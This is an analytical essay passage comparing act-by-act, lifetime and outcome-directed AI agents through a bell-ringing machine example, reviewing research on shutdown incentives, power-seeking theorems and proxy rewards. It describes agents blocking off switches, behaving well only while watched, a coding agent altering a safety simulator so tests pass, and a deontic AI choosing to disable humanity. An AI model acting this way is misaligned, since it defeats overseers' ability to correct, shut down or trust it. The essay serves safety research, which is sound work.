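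Whether a far-sighted learner resists being switched off depends on how its rewards for running compare with the zero it gets when off. Suppose the engineer subtracts 2 from every reward the machine can earn while running, so that a pull is worth −1, any other movement is worth −2, and being off is still worth 0. The act-by-act machine pulls as before, because −1 is better than −2. But a lifetime machine with d = 0.9 presses its own off switch, because that is worth −2 once, while pulling for ever is worth −1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −10. The lifetime machine's apparent preference for staying on came from how the engineer had set the rewards relative to zero, which makes no difference to a machine that only compares its present movements.

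The engineer also decides how long a "step" is. Sutton and Barto note that steps need not be fixed intervals of time, and that an action can be anything from setting the voltage of a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. A myopic learner that decides whether to go to graduate school is choosing how to spend several years. Something else has to carry out that decision, as in the robots the chapter mentions, where one agent makes high-level choices and a lower-level agent implements them. The lower-level agent might well plan far ahead and guard against interruption, even though the agent above it looks only one step ahead.

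We can't tell from this what a trained machine will do. A machine trained with d = 0.9 may never have learned to block the switch if nobody threatened to switch it off during training. If somebody did, it may have learned a fixed response to the sight of a caretaker, without any calculation.

### The robot that had reason to avoid the water

Experiments with human trainers have produced a small version of the shutdown problem. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The trainers watched the robot move and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The robot built a model of what its trainer rewarded and used it to choose its movements.

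In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, reaching the water ended the episode. People tend to give more reward than punishment, and this created what Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", sequences of movements that the robot can repeat for a net gain. A trainer creates one, for example, by rewarding a step forward and forgetting to punish the step back. A robot that gives full weight to future rewards collects more reward by repeating such a circuit for ever than by reaching the water, where the rewards stop. Two-thirds of the trainers created at least one circuit. Robots with lower discount factors performed better, and a robot with d = 0 ignores all later rewards, so the end of the episode can't deter it from reaching the water.

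The trainers wanted the robot to reach the water quickly. They used rewards to show approval of its movements, but a far-sighted robot tried to accumulate the approval.

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that a robot that reached the water went back to the start and kept collecting rewards. Reaching the water no longer meant losing future rewards, and robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now succeeded at similar rates. In the bell tower, this would be like having a caretaker who always switches the machine back on before it misses a pull.

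The far-sighted robots also had an advantage. When Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the route the robots had learned, 9 of the 19 with d = 0.99 still reached the water within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did so with d = 0.9, one of 12 with d = 1, and none with d below 0.9. When the robots started from squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with d = 0.99 found the water from every square tested. Knox and Stone conclude that these robots had learned something about the goal as well as the route, but they caution that the groups may have had different amounts of experience of the off-route squares. The samples are small and the world is tiny, but the trade-off makes sense, because a robot that learns only which movement its trainer likes in each square has little to guide it when the route changes.

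### Foresight in a learner that counts only the present

Whether setting the discount factor d to 0 produces a system that doesn't plan for its future actions depends on what the training process compares. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give an example in which a learner can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after a delay. If it chooses step by step, a low d makes it take the 1 and a high enough d makes it wait for the 2. But if whole policies are ranked by their discounted return, averaged over the states that each policy itself leads to, d has no effect on which policy comes out best, even when d = 0. Naik and colleagues show that this average always equals the policy's long-run reward per step divided by 1 − d, and that divisor is the same for every policy.

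Suppose that pulling an unmended bell rope scores 1 but snaps the rope, and the machine then waits nine steps for a replacement, which also needs mending. Mending scores 0, takes one step and makes the rope good for one pull. A machine that pulls whenever it can averages 0.1 pulls per step, while one that alternates between mending and pulling averages 0.5. If an engineer scores each step only on whether the machine pulls the rope in that step, and keeps the machine with the higher average, she will keep the one that mends. She has then selected a machine that gives up present pulls for future ones, although no step's score includes future pulls.

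*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test for this kind of leak. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays each round against its own past self. Defecting always raises its reward in the present round and lowers its reward in the next. With d = 0, a learner that counts only the present reward should defect every time. Some learning algorithms pass the test, but others learn to cooperate with their future selves. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee an act-by-act machine, and anyone who relies on myopic training has to check how the learner behaves when raising its present reward lowers a later one.

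## Why do outcome-directed systems tend to seek power, and does the argument reach systems that value only actions?

The lifetime machine blocks its off switch so that it can make more pulls. An outcome machine whose goal was for the bell to ring for years would block the same switch so that there would be more rings. Neither values staying on for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that this pattern is very general, so that systems with different final goals have reason to pursue the same few means, such as survival and resources.

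In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form in 2012. He called a means convergent if it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples are preserving itself, keeping its final goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources.

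Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these examples can be seen as kinds of power. By power he means the ability to influence what happens in the world. A dead agent has none, and money or information usually adds to it. The argument plainly covers many goals about the bell, but it is less clear how it could cover a goal that only concerns the machine's present movement.

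### Six goals and three places

Suppose the caretaker is about to switch a machine off and store it in a cupboard. The machine can allow this or block the switch. If it blocks the switch, it can go to either the rope or the window, and it will stay there for good. Its goal is a ranking of the three places it might end up. Without ties, there are six possible rankings.

| Best place | Second | Worst | What the machine does |
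|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | Rope | Window | Allows the shutdown |
| Cupboard | Window | Rope | Allows the shutdown |
| Rope | Cupboard | Window | Blocks the switch |
| Rope | Window | Cupboard | Blocks the switch |
| Window | Cupboard | Rope | Blocks the switch |
| Window | Rope | Cupboard | Blocks the switch |

Four of the six goals favour blocking the shutdown, even though none of them includes any value for having options. Blocking leads to two places and allowing the shutdown leads to one, so the best place is more likely to be one that blocking leads to.

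We can get the same result without writing out the list. If a ranking has the cupboard at the top, swapping the cupboard with the rope gives a ranking that favours blocking the switch, and so does swapping it with the window. Each ranking that favours shutdown therefore has two partners that favour staying on. If blocking the switch gave access to 500 places, each would have 500 partners, and only one ranking in 501 would favour shutdown.

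In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues studied optimal policies, which do as well as possible by a given reward function. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports that they proved certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. "Tend" here means for a majority of reward functions, so the theorem doesn't predict what an agent with any particular goal will do.

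Chess programs are a more concrete example. A program normally looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach with a formula that reflects good chess. According to one account, programmers replaced this formula with random scores and made the program play against itself. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far, and they kept more legal moves open for their own pieces. A move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to a very high score, so the program gained mobility even though the scores were not based on it.

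### What the count leaves out

Counting goals gives a probability only if each goal is as likely as its swapped partners. Engineers don't choose goals that way, and an engineer who wanted machines to accept storage might build only machines that rank the cupboard first. One commenter asked Turner whether his results would still hold if simpler goals were more probable. Another replied that swapping two outcomes makes a goal only slightly more complicated, so the swapped goals should be nearly as probable. The second commenter later withdrew this argument, but still thought similar results were likely in practice.

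Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. Clark describes a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that someone can redirect them towards different goals by changing their parameters. He also describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider the goals an agent might have learned, given its behaviour in training, and argue that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their mathematical argument assumes that training gives the agent some goal.

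Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far power-seeking theorems bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes that they provide no strong support for worries about catastrophe. Tarsney partly shares this dissatisfaction, objecting that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the environment, whereas Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of goals and situations.

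Turner also extended the theorem to goals that rank whole histories. He now thinks the extension is technically correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He thinks it treats the reward function as the agent's goal, when in practice reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training. The trained network need not have reward as its goal, and it won't behave optimally. He considers his paper with Tadepalli, which doesn't rely on optimal policies, more realistic about reward functions. His criticism affects predictions about trained systems more than the logic of the counting argument, which is still valid for a machine that actually has a ranking and acts on it.

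### Valuing the commands themselves

The six rankings concern only where the machine ends up. A goal can also rank whole histories, and whether the tendency to keep options open still holds then depends on what those histories contain.

Suppose the caretaker wants to disconnect the machine's arm and cover its camera, but will leave its computer running. The machine can allow or prevent this, and then sends a "pull" or "wait" command at each of two further steps. If it has kept its arm, "pull" moves the rope, "wait" leaves it still, and the camera shows which happened. If it has lost its arm, it can send the same commands, but nothing moves and the camera shows only darkness.

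If a goal ranks only the last thing the machine sees, there are three possibilities to rank: a moving rope, a still rope and darkness. If it ranks the whole sequence of sights, there are five, because the machine could see any of four sequences with the arm connected and only one with it disconnected. If it ranks commands and sights together, there are eight, because the machine can send any of four command sequences whether or not the arm is connected. This kind of goal can rank "pull, wait" differently from "wait, pull" even in the dark.

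| What the goal ranks | Histories if it loses the arm | Histories if it keeps the arm | Share of rankings that favour keeping it | Same share with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last sight | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of sights | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Commands and sights together | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Turner showed that this pattern holds generally. The tendency to keep control is very strong when utility depends on histories of observations, weaker when it depends on states, and absent when it depends on histories of actions and observations together. In that last case, each history that follows from losing the arm has a partner that follows from keeping it. Swapping the values of these partners turns any goal that favours keeping the arm into one that favours losing it, and vice versa, so the two kinds of goal are equally common. If every such history had a random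 value, the best behaviour would look like random twitching. Turner concludes that the tendency comes from caring about what one observes or brings about in the world.

A commenter debating the definition of consequentialism with Byrnes seems to have read Turner as showing the opposite, that preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Both claims are correct, but they concern different kinds of history. The commenter's claim matches the rise from 2/3 to 4/5 in the table, which assumes that the machine's goal assigns the same value to any two sequences of commands that produce the same sights. If the goal can depend on the commands themselves, both the rise and the original tendency disappear.

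The commenter also explained that the argument fails for short-term goals and for goals about actions for different reasons. A very short-term goal leaves out most of what power would help the agent control, while a goal about commands adds something the agent controls even without power.

Turner's result about actions assumes that the environment has no chance events and that the machine has as many commands available after losing its arm as before. Turner suspects that adding chance wouldn't bring back any interesting tendency, but he didn't work that case out. If the caretaker shut down the computer as well as removing the arm, the machine would send no more commands, so giving in would lead to only one history. Resisting would still lead to four, so four-fifths of the rankings would again favour resistance, even though they ranked commands.

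Even where the tendency disappears, some goals about actions still give a system reason to seek power. If the lifetime machine counts pulls that move the rope, it can get two by keeping its arm and none by losing it, so it resists. A machine that counts pull commands, whether or not anything moves, can get two either way and has no reason to protect its arm. The equal count means only that as many goals favour surrender as favour resistance. Many of the goals favouring surrender are very strange. One might rank "pull, wait" in the dark above everything else, for no reason that can be stated more briefly than the ranking itself.

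One critic used a log of actions to show that this kind of counting is fragile. If the engineer fits a small screen inside the camera's cover that displays each command the machine sends, the machine will see four different sequences after losing its arm. A ranking of sights alone then no longer favours keeping the arm, although nothing else in the tower has changed. The critic pointed out that such a log could be added to any environment, however large and complicated, and suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has them. Turner's side replied that the size of the log doesn't matter, because it changes the structure on which the theorem depends. That answers the mathematical point, but the critic seems to be right about predictions for real machines, because people who build a machine to ring a bell are unlikely to give it a goal about the screen.

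A goal that includes actions can also leave most of the tendency to seek power intact. Suppose a machine scores 0 for any history in which it disables its off switch, and otherwise gets a positive score that depends on the final state of the world. It won't disable the switch, but it may still gather money and tools, or lock the tower door so that the caretaker can't get in, if this leads to a higher-scoring final state.

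### One movement at a time

The act-by-act machine scores only its present movement, so the number of histories that could follow that movement does not affect its choice. If the machine has eight movements and we score them at random, each movement is the best one for an eighth of the possible scorings, however many options it opens or closes. This holds even if shutting the machine down ends its commands altogether.

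Suppose seven of the eight movements lead to shutdown and one prevents it. An outcome-directed machine with plenty to do afterwards will usually pick the one that prevents it. A machine with random scores for its movements will pick that one an eighth of the time. If seven movements keep the machine running and one shuts it down, the machine with random scores will keep itself running seven-eighths of the time. It is equally likely to choose any movement in both arrangements, but an observer who saw only the second might think it wanted to survive.

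Clark's argument about shutdown doesn't rely on counting goals. It starts from the human ability to override an AI system, which he calls the veto. For any goal that takes time to achieve, being shut down too early makes the agent less likely to achieve it. An agent that treats its goal as settled therefore does better, other things being equal, if people are less likely to use their veto. It might disable them, but it could also comply with their wishes, make itself indispensable or influence what they decide. Clark thinks the agent would compare the drawbacks of these methods, and that his argument doesn't determine which has the smallest. He also concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

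His argument applies to the dancing machine until its dance ends, and to the lifetime machine for as long as it can run. It doesn't apply to the act-by-act machine, because that machine's score is complete within a single step. Clark exempts some outcome-directed agents too. If an agent is unsure what its goal should be, or expects to make mistakes in pursuing it, human correction may help it, so it may prefer to keep the veto in place.

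### More power, by any measure

So far power has meant a larger number of available places or histories. Real choices usually involve chance, so Tarsney defines power in terms of *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

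He then proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery another option offers, plus some more. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could always shift a little more probability towards whatever it likes, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival often comes close to this, because a surviving agent can usually produce much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

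But most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

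| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while an agent that values only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely. We can't say which option a random agent is likely to take without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since agents with almost any goal would find such power attractive. Instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

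The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) reads convergence more narrowly still. As Clark reports, he argues that random desires produce only biases towards certain choices, and that the size of a bias depends on how one specifies the distribution of desires. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival. He thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. The example of the three places shows how a bias towards options can exist without a bias towards survival. If the machine could go only to the rope after blocking the switch, each side would have one place and half the rankings would favour each.

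Gallow also warns, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, such as defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences for behaviour, since an agent may take a risk or give something up to reach the more powerful position.

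### A liking or a loathing for power

Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent might be so averse to seeking power that it refuses even when doing so would serve its other goals. If we can't rule that out, we can't be certain that a random agent will take any particular option, however much power the option offers. But he doubts that this affects the weaker claim that the agent is more likely than not to take it. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, and the two possibilities should roughly cancel out.

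We can check this with the three places, where two-thirds of the goals favour blocking the switch. Suppose half of all machines also have an overriding attitude to the act of blocking, and that equally many of them love it and hate it. The other half care only about places. The share of machines that block is then

½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 7/12, or about 58%.

The tendency is weaker but remains. If every machine had an overriding attitude of this kind, exactly half would block, as in Turner's result for actions. Tarsney's remark and Turner's result are therefore compatible. Tarsney's remark is about agents that care mostly about outcomes but also have some preferences about actions, while Turner's result is about goals in which the value of the actions can override everything else.

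Tarsney presents his remark as a natural supposition that would need its own paper to investigate fully. It also depends on our ignorance, since an engineer who has tried to give her machine an aversion to disabling its switch has some reason to think that aversion more likely than attraction. The strength of that reason depends on how reliably her methods produce what she intends.

### A goal that is slightly wrong

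Marklund and colleagues give a separate argument about the danger of outcome-directed systems, without mentioning survival or resources. In their argument, a designer can't state exactly what she wants. Her *true reward* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but she can give the agent only an approximation, the *proxy reward*. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses whichever policy has the highest expected proxy reward.

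They describe a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors detect a dangerous reading and shut down part of the grid as a precaution. The agent therefore raises the level at which the sensors react and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Outages become rarer, but there is now a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could correct this mistake if she noticed it, but there are too many possible mistakes to exclude them all in advance.

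Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the performance of two kinds of system. The first, an *uninformed policy*, contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is highly skilled but has no relevant goal. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world completely to obtain the images with the highest scores.

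Marklund and colleagues assume that, in the settings they have in mind, uninformed policies do better than skilled pursuit of a random goal. The theorem doesn't prove this. The assumption is plausible for a robot that falls over when given random commands, but less so for a system that sends such commands straight to the pumps of a chemical plant.

They also need a measure of how easily an agent can bring about a given outcome. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it. Since an outcome here can be a long and detailed sequence of events, even a very capable agent can seldom produce one particular outcome exactly. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments that the agent might face. Theorem 1 states that an agent that does at least as well as the safety threshold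 must have a proxy reward that satisfies

information ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(a, b).

The information is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward, a is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline that reflects how well a capable agent does when it pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. (Precisely, b is the average true reward in that case plus half its standard deviation.) D measures the distance between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b:

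D(a, b) = a log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)).

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and dividing by p gives about 2.33 million bits.

A simplified case in the paper helps explain the multiplication. Suppose one in a hundred outcomes is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer must supply the proxy reward before anyone knows which one. The agent will then produce whichever attainable outcome has the highest proxy reward. For this outcome to be safe half the time, the designer must provide at least 2.33 bits of information per group on average. Information about one group doesn't help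 with any other, so she needs a million times as much in total.

In this example the total is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A designer could easily supply a file of that size, although even a much larger file might contain too little information about what she wants. Marklund and colleagues' claim that the requirement is impractical therefore depends on much larger numbers. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, so the theorem gives stronger support for how the amount of information required grows than for how large it is.

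The multiplication also depends on the true rewards of different outcomes being independent. An agent that learned it is fine to ring the bell over an empty square would then learn nothing about ringing it over a square with one pigeon. People rarely have preferences like that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are independent. Attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell. If the most attainable cell can be reached one time in a thousand, the requirement in our example falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330.

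They doubt that such generalisation would help much in practice. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, a cell may be no easier to reach than its members. This concern is reasonable when cells are narrow, but weaker if a cell can be as broad as "the bell rings and nobody is hurt", which a capable agent could bring about in most environments. Both theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are independent of which results the environment makes possible.

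The theorem also assumes a fixed objective. It does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy reward while the agent works, and Marklund and colleagues suggest such correction as one way to reduce the risk. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can make even a poor proxy useful. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy combined with some degree of optimisation does better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes produce different results.

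The theorem covers the outcome machine's objective, and also the lifetime machine's if its observations record the pulls. It doesn't cover the act-by-act machine's objective, because that machine's score depends on the movement and not on what follows. We could try to apply the theorem to it by treating its eight movements as the outcomes. Each movement is available with certainty, so p would be 1 and the requirement in our example would be only 2.33 bits. But we can't conclude from this small number that scoring movements is safe, because the designer's opinion of a pull depends on whether anyone is standing under the bell, and a fixed value for each movement leaves that out.

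## What harm can a system do when it does not care what happens?

The act-by-act machine's score doesn't depend on whether anyone is standing under the bell, so the machine can kill someone while aiming only at a pull. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, so such a death would be an accident in that sense. Accidental harm doesn't require a malfunction, because a system can do its task well and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid.

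### Harm without a goal

Sometimes the action is harmful in itself. Suppose the engineer gives the highest score to squeezing whatever touches the machine's palm. Usually that is the rope, but one day the caretaker reaches across to oil a joint, and the machine crushes his hand. The squeeze itself causes the injury, rather than some later effect that the machine failed to predict. To prevent this, the engineer has to change the scoring or keep people out of the machine's reach.

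The harm done by pulling a rope depends on what is at the other end. Suppose some builders untie the rope from the bell and use it to hold a prop under their scaffolding. The machine, whose forecasts go no further than the movement of the rope, pulls it, and the scaffolding falls with two builders on it.

Outcome-directed systems also ignore effects that their objectives leave out. If the rope still rang the bell but also held up the scaffolding, the outcome machine would pull it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an incomplete objective isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The outcome machine wouldn't pull the rope if the falling planks would block the bell, whereas the act-by-act machine ignores every effect of a pull, including damage to itself.

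The act-by-act machine also has no stopping point. It pulls for as long as the rope is within reach, whereas an outcome machine that aims to sound the bell once at noon can stop afterwards. At one pull every two seconds, the act-by-act machine makes 43,200 pulls a day. If each pull has a one-in-a-million chance of shaking a slate off the roof, the chance of losing a slate on a given day is about 4%, but the machine will bring down about 16 slates a year on average. The engineer could reduce this by making a pull score 1 only in the first minute of each hour, which requires a clock but does not require the machine to aim at an outcome. Some outcome machines also have no stopping point, such as one that aims to ring the bell as often as possible.

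People often restrain each other by attaching consequences to actions, as fines and contracts do. This doesn't work on the act-by-act machine. The caretaker can show it the fallen scaffolding, threaten to scrap it, or offer it a stronger rope that would allow a million extra pulls if it waits until evening, but pulling still scores 1 and waiting scores 0. The lifetime machine might well wait for the stronger rope, because that would increase its total number of pulls.

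A thief can't bribe the act-by-act machine, because it doesn't care what happens. But he doesn't need to, because if he ties the rope to the bolt of the vestry door, the machine will open the door for him.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also predicts harm without a goal, but the harm is less regular. It divides the errors of AI models into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A bell-ringer's error is all bias if he is always ten minutes early, and all variance if he is equally likely to be ten minutes early or ten minutes late. In every task and leading model the researchers measured, variance made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, although larger models were more erratic in several. The paper suggests that AI systems may sometimes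 cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The act-by-act machine fits neither description. It makes the same mistake every time, so its errors are almost all bias, yet it isn't pursuing any outcome. A system whose errors show little variance may therefore have a wrong goal or just a fixed preference for an action.

### What a fence can stop

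After the accident, the caretaker puts a fence around the rope. The act-by-act machine doesn't look for the gate, just as it didn't return from the far corner of the room. It hasn't collected tools in case someone built a fence, and it hasn't tried to win the caretaker's trust.

The act-by-act machine also has no reason to hide anything. An inspector who wants to know whether it will pull while builders are on the scaffolding can find out by watching it. The outcome machine might behave well only until she left, if it expected her to dismantle it for behaving badly. Tests of the act-by-act machine are therefore better evidence of how it will behave later, provided the test conditions resemble the later ones.

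A machine might pull a rope without aiming at any outcome. The harm it can do depends on the length of its arm, the strength of its motor, how many times it pulls, and what other people have tied to the rope. If the rope opens the sluice of a dam, one pull could flood a valley.

The table covers the case where the lifetime machine and the outcome machine both look far ahead, and the outcome machine's goal is for the bell to ring for years.

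| Event | Act-by-act machine | Lifetime machine | Outcome machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fence blocks the rope | Stays behind it | Looks for a way to the rope | Looks for a way to the rope, or another way to ring the bell |
| The caretaker comes to switch it off | Has no reason to resist | Resists if it would lose pulls | Resists if the bell would ring less |
| A pull injures someone | Pulls again | Pulls again, unless this would cost it later pulls | Rings again, unless this would cost it later rings |
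| Someone threatens it or offers a deal | Ignores them | Bargains over pulls, and may deceive | Bargains over rings, and may deceive |
| It becomes more capable | Pulls faster or more reliably | Finds more ways to protect and increase its pulls | Finds more ways to ring the bell and prevent interference |

This comparison doesn't always favour the act-by-act machine. Carlsmith describes four features of an AI system's motivation that affect whether it tries to escape human control: how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power it could gain. The act-by-act machine doesn't want power, but the prospect of failure wouldn't deter it.

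While people can still punish a machine, its aversion to failure can protect them. If the lifetime machine expects the caretaker to scrap it for injuring a builder, it will avoid injuring one. The act-by-act machine will injure the builder and let the caretaker scrap it. But if the lifetime machine becomes capable enough to overpower the caretaker, it no longer has that reason to be careful. The act-by-act machine may therefore be more dangerous than the lifetime machine when both are weak, and less dangerous when both are very capable.

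### Taking the key for its own sake

Whether the machine resists being switched off depends on which actions are scored highly. Suppose the engineer has given a score of 1 to pushing away any hand that reaches for the off switch, and 0.5 to pulling the rope. On most days the machine just pulls the rope. When the caretaker reaches for the switch, it pushes him away, although it makes no forecast of what would happen if it were off. It would do the same if he were about to fit a better motor. The theorems about power as a means to other goals don't apply here, because resisting has a high score of its own.

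Researchers have seen AI models deceive people and resist shutdown. Carlsmith thinks the models have mostly done this for goals that people can recognise, such as being helpful or finishing a task. But he says some of the results could also mean that the models have "terminalized" instrumental goals, so that drives towards things like power or survival, which would normally be means to something else, have become ends in themselves. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly suggests that a superintelligent AI might want to become larger or smarter as an end in itself, as well as for practical reasons.

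Training could produce a drive like this by rewarding the steps that lead to success. For example, a machine might learn to ring bells in a hundred towers, in ninety of which it first has to take the caretaker's key. If training strengthens whatever the machine did before the bell rang, it may strengthen taking keys as well as ringing bells. The machine might then take the key in a tower that has no bell.

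Competent agents also take precautions. People keep spare keys and savings without knowing what they will need them for. But it still matters whether the machine wants the key as a precaution or for its own sake. If the caretaker welds every door in the tower open and lets the machine learn that the key is now useless, a machine that wanted the key as a means will leave it alone, while one that values taking keys will still take it. Trying to keep a system peaceful by giving it everything it needs therefore removes only the first machine's reason for taking keys.

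The machine that pushes hands away is fairly easy to defeat, because the caretaker can cut the power in the cellar, which the machine has no reason to guard. A machine that valued the act of gaining control of something, and valued larger gains more, would be more worrying. But it would still be a poor strategist, because it would snatch one key in front of the caretaker even if waiting until dark would get it all ten.

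A machine that chooses actions because they are ways to seize power might not need much strategy. A fence stops a machine that scores only its present movement, because going around is a detour, but gaining power often requires no detour. A key opens a cash box, the money buys tools, and the tools open more doors. Each step increases the machine's control, so it could gain a lot of power while looking only one step ahead. This machine is the obvious exception to Carlsmith's claim that choosing actions for some property doesn't create a reason to seek power by default. People would have a better chance of noticing it early, since it wouldn't hide its actions unless hiding also raised its score.

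### When the rules are moral ones

An engineer might try to avoid these dangers by giving an AI system respectable moral rules about its actions. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that such rules may not make the system safe. He assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can instil any moral principles they choose, and asks what a powerful system would do if it followed one of three kinds of deontology.

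Moderate deontology gives harm much more weight than benefit, but doesn't forbid it absolutely. It may permit killing one person to save a million, but not to save just one other. D'Alessandro shows how this view can imply that having children is wrong. A new person will experience both pain and pleasure, and whoever creates that person helps to cause both. If harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the good in a typical life isn't dramatically greater than the bad, then creating a person is impermissible.

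Suppose an AI counts harm ten times as heavily as benefit, and expects a life to contain five units of good for every unit of bad. The harm then counts for 10 and the benefit for 5, so the AI judges that creating the person is wrong, even though the life is mostly good. If harm counted only twice as heavily, the figures would be 2 and 5, and creating the person would be permissible. D'Alessandro considers lowering the weight on harm in this way, but points out that a theory starts to look like consequentialism as the two weights get closer.

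Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which people come to exist. Whoever acts helps to cause all the harm in those people's lives, whereas someone who does nothing only allows harm. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, one should do as little as possible. They present this conclusion as a challenge to deontologists, not as a recommendation.

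An AI that accepted these arguments might refuse to help create people, or switch itself off. Deontological rules usually govern an agent's own conduct, so the AI wouldn't kill people to stop them having children. D'Alessandro thinks the danger arises when the AI applies the rule to its own future conduct. If it expects people to use it, or a modified version of it, to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, its response depends on how it understands the rule.

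| How the AI understands the rule | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Do no wrong now | Refuse the request and let people replace it |
| Minimise its own wrongs over time | Disable or kill humanity before people can use it |
| Minimise its own wrongs over time, using only permissible means | Persuade people to stop having children, or sterilise them if it considers that permissible |

Under the second version, the AI compares painlessly removing about 10¹⁰ people with helping to create perhaps 10²³, which is ten trillion times as many. D'Alessandro calls this an easy choice for such a system.

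But this AI, like the lifetime machine, acts now to change a total, except that it aims to keep the total low. Carlsmith's honest agent checks only its present action. An AI that applied its prohibition in the same way would refuse to help create people, but would have no reason to stop anyone from modifying it.

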